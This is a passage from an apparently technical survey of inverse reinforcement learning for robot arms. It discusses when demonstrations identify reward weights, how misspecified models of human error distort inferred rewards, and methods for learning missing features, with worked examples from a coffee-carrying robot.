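| 1 | 1 | 0.4, 1.6 | 1.0, 1.0 | either |
| 0 | 2 | 0.4, 1.6 | 0.4, 1.6 | right, beside the laptop |
| 5 | −3 | 0.4, 1.6 | 3.4, −1.4 | left |

All four pairs of weights give identical scores on the old desk, so they fit the demonstrations equally well. Their scores differ on the new desk, and with one pair the robot carries the coffee right past the keyboard.

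What the robot does then depends on choices its engineers made, perhaps without thinking about walls. A penalty on the squares of the weights selects 1 and 1, the pair with the smallest sum of squares. These weights favor neither route, so the robot chooses by other criteria, such as path length. A Bayesian robot keeps the whole range of possibilities, but its belief about how the total of 2 divides between laptop and wall comes entirely from its prior.

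The same reasoning works for any features. Under the noisily rational model, the relative probability of two trajectories is

P(ξ | w) / P(ξ′ | w) = exp(β w·(φ(ξ) − φ(ξ′)))

The weights affect the person's choice only through the differences w·(φ(ξ) − φ(ξ′)) between available trajectories. If a change to the weights leaves all of these differences the same, no demonstration can reveal it. On the old desk, adding 1 to the laptop weight and subtracting 1 from the wall weight is such a change. Demonstrations therefore identify the weights only along directions in which the features of the available trajectories differ.

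What demonstrations reveal depends on which trajectories were available to the teacher, not just on which ones were demonstrated. A teacher who keeps the cup upright every time could have tilted it, so the lack of tilt is evidence that the teacher wants it upright. But if the teacher works in an empty room, there is no one to pass close to, so the demonstrations contain no evidence about how much space the robot should give people.

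Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this using curvature, which measures how sharply the teacher's behaviour would change if the weights moved in a given direction. A few demonstrations are enough to infer the weights along a direction with high curvature, but no number is enough if the curvature is zero. They trace the zero-curvature directions to reward shaping and to states that nobody can reach.

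Features that nearly move together also cause problems in practice. In the noisily rational model for a fixed scene, the curvature along a direction is proportional to the variance of the corresponding combination of features across trajectories. Suppose the sum of the two distances has a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, while their difference has a standard deviation of 1 centimetre and varies only because the laptop isn't perfectly aligned with the wall. The robot then needs roughly 400 times as many demonstrations to learn the difference between the weights as precisely as their sum. A reward network that learns from raw camera images has far more than two features that can move together.

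### When the ambiguity does harm

If the laptop never leaves the wall, the robot doesn't need to know whether the person wants to avoid the laptop or the wall, because all the weights that fit the demonstrations give each route the same score. In general, for a noisily rational teacher, rewards that fit equally well predict the same behaviour in the same scene with the same dynamics. This is only partly true for a perfectly optimal teacher, because a reward of zero everywhere fits the demonstrations but also makes spilling the coffee optimal.

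Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, make the cost depend on what the robot will use the reward for. Imitating the teacher in the original environment requires only that the robot earn about as much as the teacher did. Planning in an environment with different dynamics requires knowing how the reward ranks behaviour that the teacher never had the chance to show. They point out that most popular methods pick an arbitrary reward from the set and proceed as if it were the true one, without estimating what the mistake might cost. (Their own method chooses behaviour that does as well as possible under the worst reward in the set.)

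Reward shaping can also do harm in a new environment, depending on how the robot stores the reward. In the three-state example, suppose the robot has learned the new rewards as fixed numbers for each action, with 5 for heading to the waypoint and 1 for going straight to the end. If a chair then blocks the way, heading for the waypoint triggers a safety stop that ends the attempt. The robot should go straight to the end, which earns 6 under the original reward, while heading for the waypoint earns only 1. But the learned numbers still favor the waypoint, so the robot triggers the safety stop. Had it stored the additions as a formula and recomputed them from where the arm ended up, heading for the waypoint would score 1 − 5 = −4, below the 1 for going straight to the end, and the robot would choose correctly. The guarantee from Ng and colleagues holds in any environment, but only for additions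 computed from the actual next state.

### Learning from more than one scene

If two features always move together, the obvious remedy is to rearrange the desk. With the laptop on the right and β = 1, a noisily rational teacher would take the left route 77%, 50%, 23% or 99% of the time under the four pairs of weights in the table. Enough demonstrations on the new desk would therefore tell the four pairs apart, which more demonstrations on the old desk would not do.

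Amin and Singh showed that if the experimenter can choose any dynamics, a well-chosen series of environments can settle everything about the reward except the ambiguities that no experiment can remove, such as scale and an added constant. Their procedure first has the teacher choose between pairs of states until it finds the best and the worst. For each remaining state, it then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the teacher is about indifferent. Those odds give the state's reward. The procedure tests many states at once, so the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the permitted error.

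The conditions are demanding. The reward must depend only on the state, the teacher must be perfectly optimal, and the experimenter must see what the teacher would do everywhere. The experimenter also needs unlimited control of the environment, which Amin and Singh call unrealistic. Nobody can build a desk, for example, on which a cup jumps at random to the best or the worst position.

They also tested a limited version, in which the experimenter could only add walls to a maze of 100 squares. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. Even the best of 100 mazes, used alone, left an error above 5 on the worst square. After 25 random mazes, the better of two random methods had an error of 0.97, nearly enough to confuse a square worth 1 with a worthless one. The error fell to 0.27 when the program picked each maze to rule out as many of the remaining candidate rewards as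 it could. Random variety was therefore enough to find the main goal, but the mazes had to be chosen deliberately to find the minor preferences.

A robot needs fewer environments when its teacher is noisily rational, because the teacher's choices also show how strong each preference is. Cao and colleagues proved that two environments can be enough to recover the whole reward up to an added constant. The environments must have the same reward but differ sufficiently in their dynamics or discount factor, and the robot must know the teacher's noise level. In their 10-state test, adding the behaviour of a very short-sighted teacher (γ = 0.25) to that of a far-sighted one (γ = 0.95) made the errors in the recovered reward about ten times smaller. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three teachers and confirms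 that one degree of freedom always remains if the robot sees only behaviour.

Two environments that differ only slightly satisfy the theorem, but Cao and colleagues warn that small errors in estimating the teacher's behaviour can then cause large errors in the reward. The result also depends on knowing each teacher's discount factor, which we don't know in advance for people. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) tried a small problem with two teachers whose discount factors were unknown. Every pair of discount factors tested had a reward that fitted both teachers perfectly, but about 40% of those rewards did badly on new tasks.

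For a robot arm, rearranging objects is more practical than finding people with different degrees of patience. Villin and colleagues note that a laboratory can easily change where objects start, how heavy they are or how much friction they have, while every demonstration takes a skilled person's time. Their method cycles through a list of available environments until it has a rough estimate of the weights. It then chooses, for each new demonstration, the environment where the teacher's behaviour would reveal most about the weights that are still uncertain. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods to learn rewards that transferred equally well.

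The method tries to recover only the parts of the reward that affect behaviour in the environments on the list. This is sensible, but it relies heavily on whoever writes the list. The theory assumes that the robot knows the right features and the teacher's noise level. For environments not on the list, it allows for an error that more demonstrations cannot remove. If the laptop is against the wall in every arrangement the engineers thought of, the method cannot choose an arrangement that separates the two.

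## What if the robot misjudges how people make mistakes?

Every method described so far needs a formula for how wishes turn into behaviour. The usual formula, the noisily rational model, treats mistakes as random, but many mistakes aren't. Someone who underestimates how long a heavy arm takes to stop will overshoot in the same direction every time, and a robot that expects only random errors will conclude that the person wanted the arm to go that far. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a robot cannot learn both a person's wishes and their habits of error from the same demonstrations without some further assumption about people.

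### One behaviour, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which is the rule that turns any reward into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness. The robot observes only the behaviour that the reward and planner produce together. To make the robot's task as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume it already knows what the person would do in every situation.

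For any reward at all, some planner turns it into the observed behaviour, if only a planner that ignores the reward and always does the same thing. So the behaviour rules out no reward. Ann, who takes the far path past the laptop 88% of the time, could be any of these people:

| Weight on distance from the laptop | How she turns wishes into choices | Far path |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | noisily rational, β = 1 | 88% |
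| −2 | anti-rational, β = −1 (favours whatever scores worse) | 88% |
| 0 | habit, whatever she wants | 88% |

The noisily rational formula contains β and the weights only as a product, so flipping the sign of both leaves its predictions unchanged. A rational Ann and an anti-rational Ann with the opposite wishes therefore make the same choices on every desk. Rearranging the desk could separate the effect of the laptop from that of the wall, but it can't tell the two Anns apart. A robot that settles on the wrong Ann will carry the coffee right beside the keyboard. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem showing that, whatever the robot does, some reward that fits the person's behaviour makes the robot's loss at least half the largest loss possible.

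When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out both. Running the planner on the reward reproduces the behaviour, so no pair that fits can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. But some absurd pairs are hardly longer than that description. One combines the behaviour, as a fixed habit, with a reward of zero. Another has a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and a reward of 1 for doing whatever the person does. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward in this second pair gives a third.

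They then argue that the true pair is longer than these. A realistic planner has to specify how biased the person is in each situation, for instance why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Behaviour alone doesn't determine what counts as a mistake, since people from different cultures, and even the same person on different occasions, disagree about it. This argument is a conjecture, and program length depends on the programming language. Even if the conjecture is wrong, the true pair and its double negative differ by little more than two minus signs, so in any sensible language simplicity isn't enough to distinguish what a person wants from the opposite.

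### What it takes to break the tie

Nobody seriously believes that Ann is anti-rational. Assuming that β is positive rules that out, and every robot in the earlier sections makes this assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that such assumptions solve the problem. They call these normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as acting sensibly and can't come from observation alone. People often agree about each other's motives, so they must share some normative assumptions.

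Other kinds of evidence can help too. In one of their examples, Alice has a very strong poker hand, but Bob is betting confidently. She calls, for one of two opposite reasons. Either she wants his money and trusts the odds, or she wants to flatter him by losing and trusts his confidence. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, provided we knew what the program's variables meant. It would be easier to ask a human Alice. But her answer is also behaviour, so it only helps a robot that assumes she mostly means what she says.

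Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much a robot would have to assume. They simulated twelve kinds of demonstrator in 14-by-14 mazes where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One kind was optimal, five had biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and the other six were noisy versions of these. A neural network used 8,000 demonstrations to learn how a demonstrator plans, assuming the demonstrator plans the same way in every maze.

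That assumption alone doesn't determine whether rewards are positive or negative. For one version of the algorithm, the researchers therefore also assumed that demonstrators are close to optimal, and built this in by first training the network on simulated optimal agents. For another version, they provided the true rewards for 7,000 of the demonstrations. They scored each inferred reward by how much true reward a perfect planner would collect by following it.

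| Assumption about the demonstrator | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| plans the same way in every maze | 2.6% |
| is optimal | 67.0% |
| is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| plans the same way, and close to optimally | 86.4% |
| plans the same way, with most rewards known | 89.5% |

The version with the fewest assumptions inferred nearly worthless rewards, yet it predicted behaviour well. For an optimal demonstrator in new mazes, it predicted 72% of moves correctly, compared with 64% for the version that started close to optimal. A robot that chose between explanations by how well they predict people would have picked the worse reward. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in a working system, and the modest assumption of starting close to optimal removed most of it.

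Learning the planner reduced accuracy because the network planned only approximately. When the researchers replaced it with an exact calculation that assumed an optimal demonstrator, the score for such a demonstrator rose from about 87% to 98%. The exact calculation also scored higher than both learning methods on all five demonstrators that were biased but not noisy. However, it scored only 8.7% on a demonstrator whose only fault was random noise. In these mazes, ignoring noise lowered the score far more than ignoring any particular bias. Shah and colleagues did not test real people, whose biases may matter more than these.

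### The cost of a slightly wrong model

No model of people will be exactly right, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) defines success as inferring a reward equivalent to the true one, for example one that ranks all possible behaviours in the same order. The robot infers a reward that would produce the observed behaviour if its model were right, so it succeeds only if the person behaves exactly as the model predicts for some reward equivalent to their own.

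An incorrect β changes only the scale of the inferred weights, though it can still make a Bayesian robot far too confident, as the two-path example showed. An incorrect discount factor can distort the relative sizes of the inferred rewards. Suppose a hurried person always discounts by half per step. A reward of 10 one step later is worth only 5 to them now, so they take an immediate reward of 6 instead. A robot that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 can explain this choice only if the later reward is below 6.7.

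In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) summarise their proofs that the standard model of people as optimal is highly sensitive to error, while the noisily rational model tolerates at least moderate error. They also proved that no standard model tolerates a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of how actions change the world. This is a problem in practice because engineers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

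A pass-or-fail test treats a tiny change in the ranking of behaviours the same as a complete reversal. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore measures the distance between rewards, ignoring differences due to shaping and scale. The distance is 0 if two rewards rank all behaviours the same way and 1 if they rank them in exactly opposite ways. Skalse and Abate conclude that even very mild errors in the model of human behaviour can produce very large errors in the inferred reward.

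Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, but they begin with an equally bleak theorem. When actions are continuous, then for any model and any set of demonstrations, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose reward the robot gets badly wrong. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the robot sees one choice. The person is noisily rational, except that if their reward parameter is below 0.001, they are a billion times as likely to pick a number extremely close to the one the robot saw. If the range of favoured numbers is narrow enough, this person's behaviour hardly differs from the model overall. But the choice the robot saw is overwhelming evidence that the parameter is tiny, and the robot's model doesn't account for this.

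Such a person has to have a quirk at precisely the actions in the data, which is unlikely by accident. Hong and colleagues rule these cases out with a condition called strong log-concavity. It requires the logarithm of each choice's probability to curve downwards by at least some amount c as the reward weights change. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate has made someone prefer it to vanilla, raising it further never makes them switch back. If both the person and the model meet the condition, then

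average squared error in w ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between person and model

The divergence here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The average covers only the situations the person gets into, so the model's errors about situations that never arise don't affect it.

On the two-path desk, with β = 1 and weights between −2 and 2, c is 0.105. Suppose Ann's true weight is 2, but she takes the far path 84% of the time instead of the 88% the model predicts. The divergence is 0.007, so the bound on the squared error is 0.14. The robot infers a weight of 1.66, so the actual squared error is 0.12.

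The guarantee is much weaker for strong preferences. If weights can go up to 6, c drops to 0.0025, and the same divergence allows a squared error about 40 times as large. A person with a weight of 6 should pass near the laptop about once in 400 trips. If distraction raises that to once in 50, the robot infers a weight of 3.9. When two features always change together, like the distances to the laptop and to the wall behind it, c is zero and the bound places no limit on the error.

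Hong and colleagues exclude that last case by assuming that only one reward fits the data best. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption is false in most real problems, and that nobody has established when log-concavity holds. They also object to measuring error by the plain distance between weights. Weights of 0.01 and −0.01 are very close but represent opposite preferences, while weights of 1 and 100 are far apart but produce the same ranking.

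The two groups disagree less about discount factors than it first appears. Hong and colleagues prove that the divergence grows at most in proportion to the error in the discount factor, but the multiplier includes 1/((1 − γ)(1 − γ′)), where γ and γ′ are the person's and the model's discount factors. That term is 200 when the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.95, so the bound still allows a small error to cause a large divergence.

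Hong and colleagues also collected demonstrations from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a simple spacecraft-landing game. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching a landing pad off to one side. The researchers trained one policy to imitate all ten players, treated it as the true human, and blended it with near-optimal play in varying proportions to make models of increasing accuracy. The error in the pad's inferred position shrank as the model improved. This is encouraging, but the pad's position was the only unknown, and blending moves a model directly towards the policy treated as the true human. An engineer who corrects one bias but misses another may not see the same improvement.

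For a robot arm with a handful of weighted features, a roughly correct model of how people make mistakes probably gives roughly correct weights, as long as the scenes vary every feature and the person's errors aren't all in the same direction. There is much less reason to expect this of a reward network that learns from camera images.

### Comparing people with what they could have done

Some errors come from the interface, and a robot can allow for these without a full theory of human psychology. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) describes someone who uses a joystick to teach an assistive arm to carry coffee. The person wants the cup upright but can't control the arm well enough to avoid spilling. The standard robot compares this attempt with every motion the arm could make, finds that many would have spilled less, and infers that the person likes spilling.

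The mistake lies in the list of alternatives behind the normalising term Z(w), which Jonnavittula and Losey call the person's choice set. Suppose the possible motions spill 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the coffee, and the best this person can manage is 75%. The robot considers two equally likely rewards. One gives a point for each quarter of the cup kept, and the other gives a point for each quarter spilled. With β = 1, the results of one demonstration are:

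| Alternatives on the list | Probability of the demonstration if the person wants to keep the coffee | … if they want to spill it | Belief that they want to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| all five motions | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| only 75% and 100% | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

After three such demonstrations, identical in both cases, the belief is 0.002 with the full list and 0.95 with the short one.

A robot can't know exactly what a person can do, so Jonnavittula and Losey ask whether it is safer to overestimate or underestimate the person's abilities. They prove that, with a perfectly rational user, a robot that assumes the person can make motions they can't may become certain of the wrong reward. If it instead leaves out motions the person can make, at worst it learns nothing. Waiting for people to reveal their limits takes too long because they try to show their best. With only two possible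 motions and β = 5, the chance of seeing the worse one in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%.

Their algorithm instead builds the list from the demonstrations. It adds small random deformations to them, as if the joystick had slipped. It also searches for similar motions that need fewer joystick commands or in which the commands change less. The robot then looks for a reward under which the person's demonstrations score higher than these similar or easier alternatives.

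Ten students tested this with a seven-jointed arm and a joystick that controlled only two directions at a time. The researchers made three tasks hard in different ways. Participants had to drop rubbish in a bin behind an obstacle without being able to rotate the gripper, stack a marker while the arm moved erratically, and carry coffee with an arm that tilted the cup whenever it crossed the table. Each person gave three to five demonstrations per task. The algorithm recovered the intended weights more accurately than standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning or a method that used only random deformations, and participants rated it significantly higher than both (p < 0.01).

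The tasks suited the method because the researchers had made sure that nobody could show what they wanted. The robot would make the opposite mistake with a skilled person who spilled three quarters of the cup on purpose. The arithmetic in the table would be the same, so the robot would put the probability that they had meant to keep the coffee at 73%. Jonnavittula and Losey also note that the settings for generating alternatives need tuning, possibly for each environment.

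### Teachers who are still learning

A person's limits change with practice, as they did in the button-pressing study by Sakr and colleagues, but most algorithms assume that all demonstrations come from one fixed way of behaving.

*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) tested this assumption with simulated people in a grid of 25 squares. The observer had to infer which of 25 possible rewards the person had, so a blind guess would be right 4% of the time. When the observer treated a learning person as fixed, the probability it assigned to the true reward was barely above 4% after 181 demonstrations. Treating a fixed person as a learner was about as bad. The errors were usually much less harmful when the observer correctly assumed that the person was learning but was wrong about how.

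The early demonstrations misled the observer most, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before the recording starts. But rehearsal also removes information. Suppose someone can press one of two buttons, and each gives an apple or a banana at random. An expert knows the buttons are equivalent, so their choices don't show which fruit they prefer. A beginner who gets a banana and then switches buttons reveals a preference for apples, because they still think the button matters. In the grid, learners gave the observer more information than fixed demonstrators when behaviour was very noisy (β = 2), and less when it was fairly reliable (β = 10).

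Other errors can be informative in the same way. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a person near a hole with two different prizes around it. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever prize they prefer, but an optimist takes the risk and heads for their favourite. The robot can infer the optimist's preference from this only if it knows the person is an optimist.

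All of these people were simulated. Giles and Chan point out that nobody knows real people's true rewards or how they learn, so there is nothing to check the inference against.

### Estimating skill along with wishes

A robot can also treat β as unknown and infer it together with the weights. Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020), in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, define expertise as how reliably someone chooses what serves their own aims, and update a joint belief:

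P(w, β | ξ) ∝ P(ξ | w, β) × P(w) × P(β)

One version of the method scores a fixed list of combinations, which is fast but fails if none of them describes the person well. The other searches the continuous range for the best fit. In simulation, joint inference gave errors about a hundred times smaller on average than inference with wrong assumptions about the person's preferences and skill.

But the robot can still infer only the product of β and the weights from behaviour, so it can't tell whether Ann is careful with a mild preference or careless with a strong one. The method separates these explanations only by limiting the range of values it allows. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues require every weight to lie between zero and a maximum, which also excludes the anti-rational explanation. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, that range is a normative assumption.

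The robot has more information when several people with the same wishes give demonstrations. If Ann takes the far path 88% of the time and Carl takes it 62% of the time, and both have the same weights, Ann's β must be four times Carl's. The robot can then rely more on her demonstrations. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) applies this idea of estimating each demonstrator's skill to mixed sets of demonstrations. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that people share the same wishes, because Carl's data would look the same if he controlled the arm well but cared less about laptops. A single β per person also can't describe someone who is careful with the cup but inattentive to the laptop.

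### Limiting the mistakes instead of modelling them

Kim and colleagues raise a different objection, that methods that fit probabilities tend to give a high reward to whatever demonstrators do often. Estimating who is most skilled doesn't correct a mistake that everyone makes. Their 2026 method keeps every reward under which each teacher falls short of the best by no more than a stated limit.

Their limit serves as a normative assumption. If the reward is 1 for the far path and 0 for the near one, Ann earns 0.88 on average, 0.12 short of the best possible. Under the opposite reward, she would fall 0.88 short. A limit of 0.2 on this shortfall keeps the first reward and excludes the second, without any formula for how she makes mistakes.

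Kim and colleagues prove that this can work even if no teacher is close to optimal, as long as the teachers' combined behaviour exposes the flaws in every wrong reward. They tested it on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts, where each simulated teacher knew only one. With one teacher, the best route scored 0.39 lower under the inferred reward than the behaviour that reward wrongly favoured. With all 20 teachers, the gap was 0.04. For maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the gap fell only from 0.56 to 0.55, because in nearly all the data the teachers still took the long way round.

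Kim and colleagues also trained a small language model on arithmetic problems, using demonstrations from five demonstrators, each limited to one of five tools. The learned scores ranked a fully correct answer above a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The maximum entropy method averaged 32%, worse than chance. They ran no robot experiments, and people who steer a robot arm badly may not make the same kinds of mistakes as demonstrators who know only one shortcut out of twenty.

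Someone also has to set the limits. If they are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them while watching performance on held-out data. Tighter limits exclude more rewards, but they can also exclude the teacher's true reward. For example, a distracted teacher who cares about the laptop but passes near it half the time falls 0.5 short under their own reward, so a limit of 0.2 would exclude it.

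## What if the robot does not know which features matter?

So far, the robot has usually started with the right features and only had to learn their weights. In practice, engineers choose the features, and they may leave out something the person cares about. They can avoid this by letting the robot learn from raw joint positions or camera images, but then it has to work out which few of the thousands of inputs matter.

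### A feature missing from the list

If a person steers the cup around some papers, and the robot has a feature for the laptop but none for papers, every method described so far will still return a weight for the laptop. A Bayesian robot does no better, because it only finds the most likely of its candidate weights, and here none of them is right.

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) propose checking whether a demonstration is improbable under all the candidate weights. If it is, the robot's list of features is probably incomplete. They infer the rationality coefficient β together with the weights, as Carreno-Medrano and colleagues later did to estimate skill, but they treat β as a measure of how well the robot's features explain what the person did. The robot can infer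 only the product of β and the weights from behaviour, so they fix the overall size of the weights at 1 to make β values comparable.

For example, suppose three paths cross the desk at distances 0, 1 and 2 from the laptop. Distance from the laptop is the robot's only feature, and its weight is either +1 or −1. β is 0, 1 or 3, and all six combinations of weight and β are initially equally likely. The person takes the middle path because papers lie on the other two. The middle path is never best under the robot's model, since a weight of +1 favors the far path and −1 favors the near one. For either weight, the probability of choosing the middle path is 0.33 if β is 0, 0.24 if β is 1 and 0.05 if β is 3. The demonstration therefore raises the probability that β is 0 from 0.33 to 0.53.

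| Demonstrations | Belief that the weight is +1, with β fixed at 3 | Same belief, with β inferred | Probability that β is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 far | 0.998 | 0.82 | 0.28 |
| 3 far | over 0.999 | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| 1 middle | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 1 far, 2 middle | 0.998 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

In the last row, someone has moved the papers before one of the demonstrations, so the person takes the far path once. With β fixed at 3, the robot becomes almost certain that the person wants distance from the laptop. If the robot infers β instead, it treats the two middle paths as a sign that its model fits this person poorly, so it learns much less from the far path.

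Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot with low confidence could stop and ask for clarification, or ignore the input and carry on. They tested the check with 12 people who guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot had features for efficient motion, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop. When people tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right weights. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, the robot's belief spread over all the weights at the lowest values of β.

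The check failed when the missing feature was correlated with a known one. When people stood in a different place, with the robot's start and goal unchanged, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. The check also raised a false alarm because the engineers had defined closeness to the table as a sum over the whole path, so the ideal motion dropped straight to the table and then skimmed along it. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which the robot treated as noise, and it needed several demonstrations to recognise what they wanted. A low β can therefore come from a missing feature, a badly defined one or an unsteady hand.

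The same idea applies when a person pushes a moving robot to correct it. Bobu and colleagues estimate β from how efficient the push was:

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the push, u* is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the penalty on effort. Suppose the robot's only feature is height, and someone pushes it down with 3 units of force and sideways with 4. The downward part alone would have changed the height just as much, so the difference in the formula is 25 − 9 = 16. If the sideways force were only 1 unit, the difference would be 1 and β would be 16 times as high. The large sideways force suggests that the person was correcting something other than height.

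Twelve more people tested this on a real robot arm. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, estimating β brought its behaviour significantly closer to what the researchers had told people to teach (p = 0.001). When it had the feature, estimating β made no significant difference. Participants noticed fewer unwanted changes, but they didn't rate the robot as significantly better at the task. Low confidence stops the robot from learning the wrong thing, but the robot still has no feature for what the person wanted.

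### Teaching a new feature

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, let the person supply the missing feature. When β falls below a threshold after a push, the robot asks for feature traces, which are movements from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach closeness to the laptop, the person puts the robot's hand directly above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable, then repeats this in other directions and from other heights.

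The person never has to put a number on closeness, which people do unreliably. A neural network learns the feature from the order of the states in each trace. For any two states, it gives the probability that the first has the higher value as

P(φ(s) > φ(s′)) = exp φ(s) / (exp φ(s) + exp φ(s′))

and training raises this probability whenever s came earlier. A trace of 31 states, the average in these experiments, provides 465 such comparisons. A second part of the training objective makes all the traces start at the same high value and end at the same low one. Once the robot has the feature, it goes back to the push it couldn't explain and uses it to update the weights.

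A researcher using a real arm could teach height above the table or distance from a laptop with four traces. A feature that covered two objects and the space between them needed more. Twelve novices then taught three features in a simulator, with ten traces for each. Their features were less accurate than the experts', though the difference was not significant, and far better than untrained networks.

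The researchers also tested whether taught features lead to better rewards. They compared a robot that learned missing features from traces with a reward network that received the known features and had to learn everything else from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm. With one feature missing, the robot that used traces recovered the reward more accurately, even when novices had taught the feature. When the robot started with no features, expert traces still helped with rewards that combined two or three features, but novice traces gave no reliable advantage. The novices had to drag a three-dimensional arm with a mouse because of the pandemic, so they might do better in person.

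The participants also had an easier job than real users would, because the researchers told them which feature to teach. Someone who dislikes how a robot moves may not know which feature is responsible. Bobu and colleagues add that people might not know how to demonstrate an abstract feature such as comfort.

### Learning without a list

A robot can also learn without a list of features. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) use three kinds of comparison to train neural networks that score states directly. A demonstration should score higher than slightly deformed copies of itself. When a person corrects part of the robot's motion, the corrected part should score higher than the original. When the person compares two trajectories, the preferred one should score higher. All three use the same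 formula as feature traces, applied to the rewards of whole trajectories or parts of them. Each comparison involves only two trajectories, so the robot never has to estimate Z(w), the sum over everything the person could have done.

The method assumes that a person's input is, on average, better than its deformed copies. Mehta and Losey point out that the assumption fails for someone with a persistent bias, such as a teacher who can't reach the far side of the table and so always stops short.

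They compared their method with DemPref, which learns weights for a fixed list of features from demonstrations and preference queries. Each of 500 simulated people had a reward with three features (distance to a bowl, distance to a ball and height above the table), gave one demonstration and answered ten queries. The researchers measured regret, the difference in true reward between the best trajectory and the robot's. When DemPref had all three features, it did better than the networks. With one feature removed, its regret grew as people answered more queries, because it treated every answer as evidence about the two remaining features. The networks, which were given no features, finished with lower regret than this version.

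A second comparison, on a different arm, included feature traces. Simulated people taught three tasks, each with two features, the distance to the goal and one feature of how the arm should move. When both features were known, the networks did as well as the feature-based methods on one task and worse than at least one of them on the other two. When one or both features were missing, the networks had significantly lower regret than the feature-trace method on every task, even though that method received ten extra traces for each missing feature.

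This may not contradict the finding by Bobu and colleagues that taught features beat a reward network, because the two groups trained their networks differently and measured different things. Mehta and Losey scored the trajectory the robot finally chose, while Bobu and colleagues also checked the reward at 10,000 states across the arm's whole reach, many of them far from any training data. A network can find a good path for the task it was taught even if the reward it learned is wrong elsewhere.

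Mehta and Losey also tested the new method with fifteen real people, who each taught an arm one of three tasks, with six inputs per method. The new method had significantly lower regret than two other reward-learning methods on all three tasks, but it significantly beat behaviour cloning only on the task of keeping the arm away from the user.

### Too many candidates

A robot that learns from raw states can consider almost anything a person might care about, but it can also mistake coincidences in the demonstrations for preferences. A trajectory in the coffee simulation by Merker and colleagues contains 2,289 numbers, 109 for each state. Suppose a network takes them all as input, and each irrelevant number is equally likely to fall above or below its usual value in any demonstration. An irrelevant number then has a 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16 chance of falling on the same side in all of five demonstrations.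 If nearly all the numbers are irrelevant, about 140 of them will look like something the teacher did on purpose. With ten demonstrations, only four or five would. A network that scores one state at a time has only 109 inputs, but it can combine them in many ways, and some of those combinations will also fit the demonstrations by chance.

More demonstrations remove coincidences of this kind, but not patterns built into the scene. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a cup that always stands next to a bowl during training. A robot that learns from images may find the cup by looking at the bowl. It will then pick up the cup in every training scene but fail when someone moves the bowl. The wall and the laptop caused the same trouble, but they were known features, so an engineer could see both on the list.

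Recent experiments show that even a few irrelevant inputs can greatly increase the number of demonstrations a robot needs. In the mug task by Hwang and colleagues, each state has only 19 numbers. A reward network given the person's instruction but no guidance on which numbers to ignore needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations as one trained to ignore the numbers a language model had marked as irrelevant. On a real arm, training with perfectly accurate markings reduced regret by 59%.

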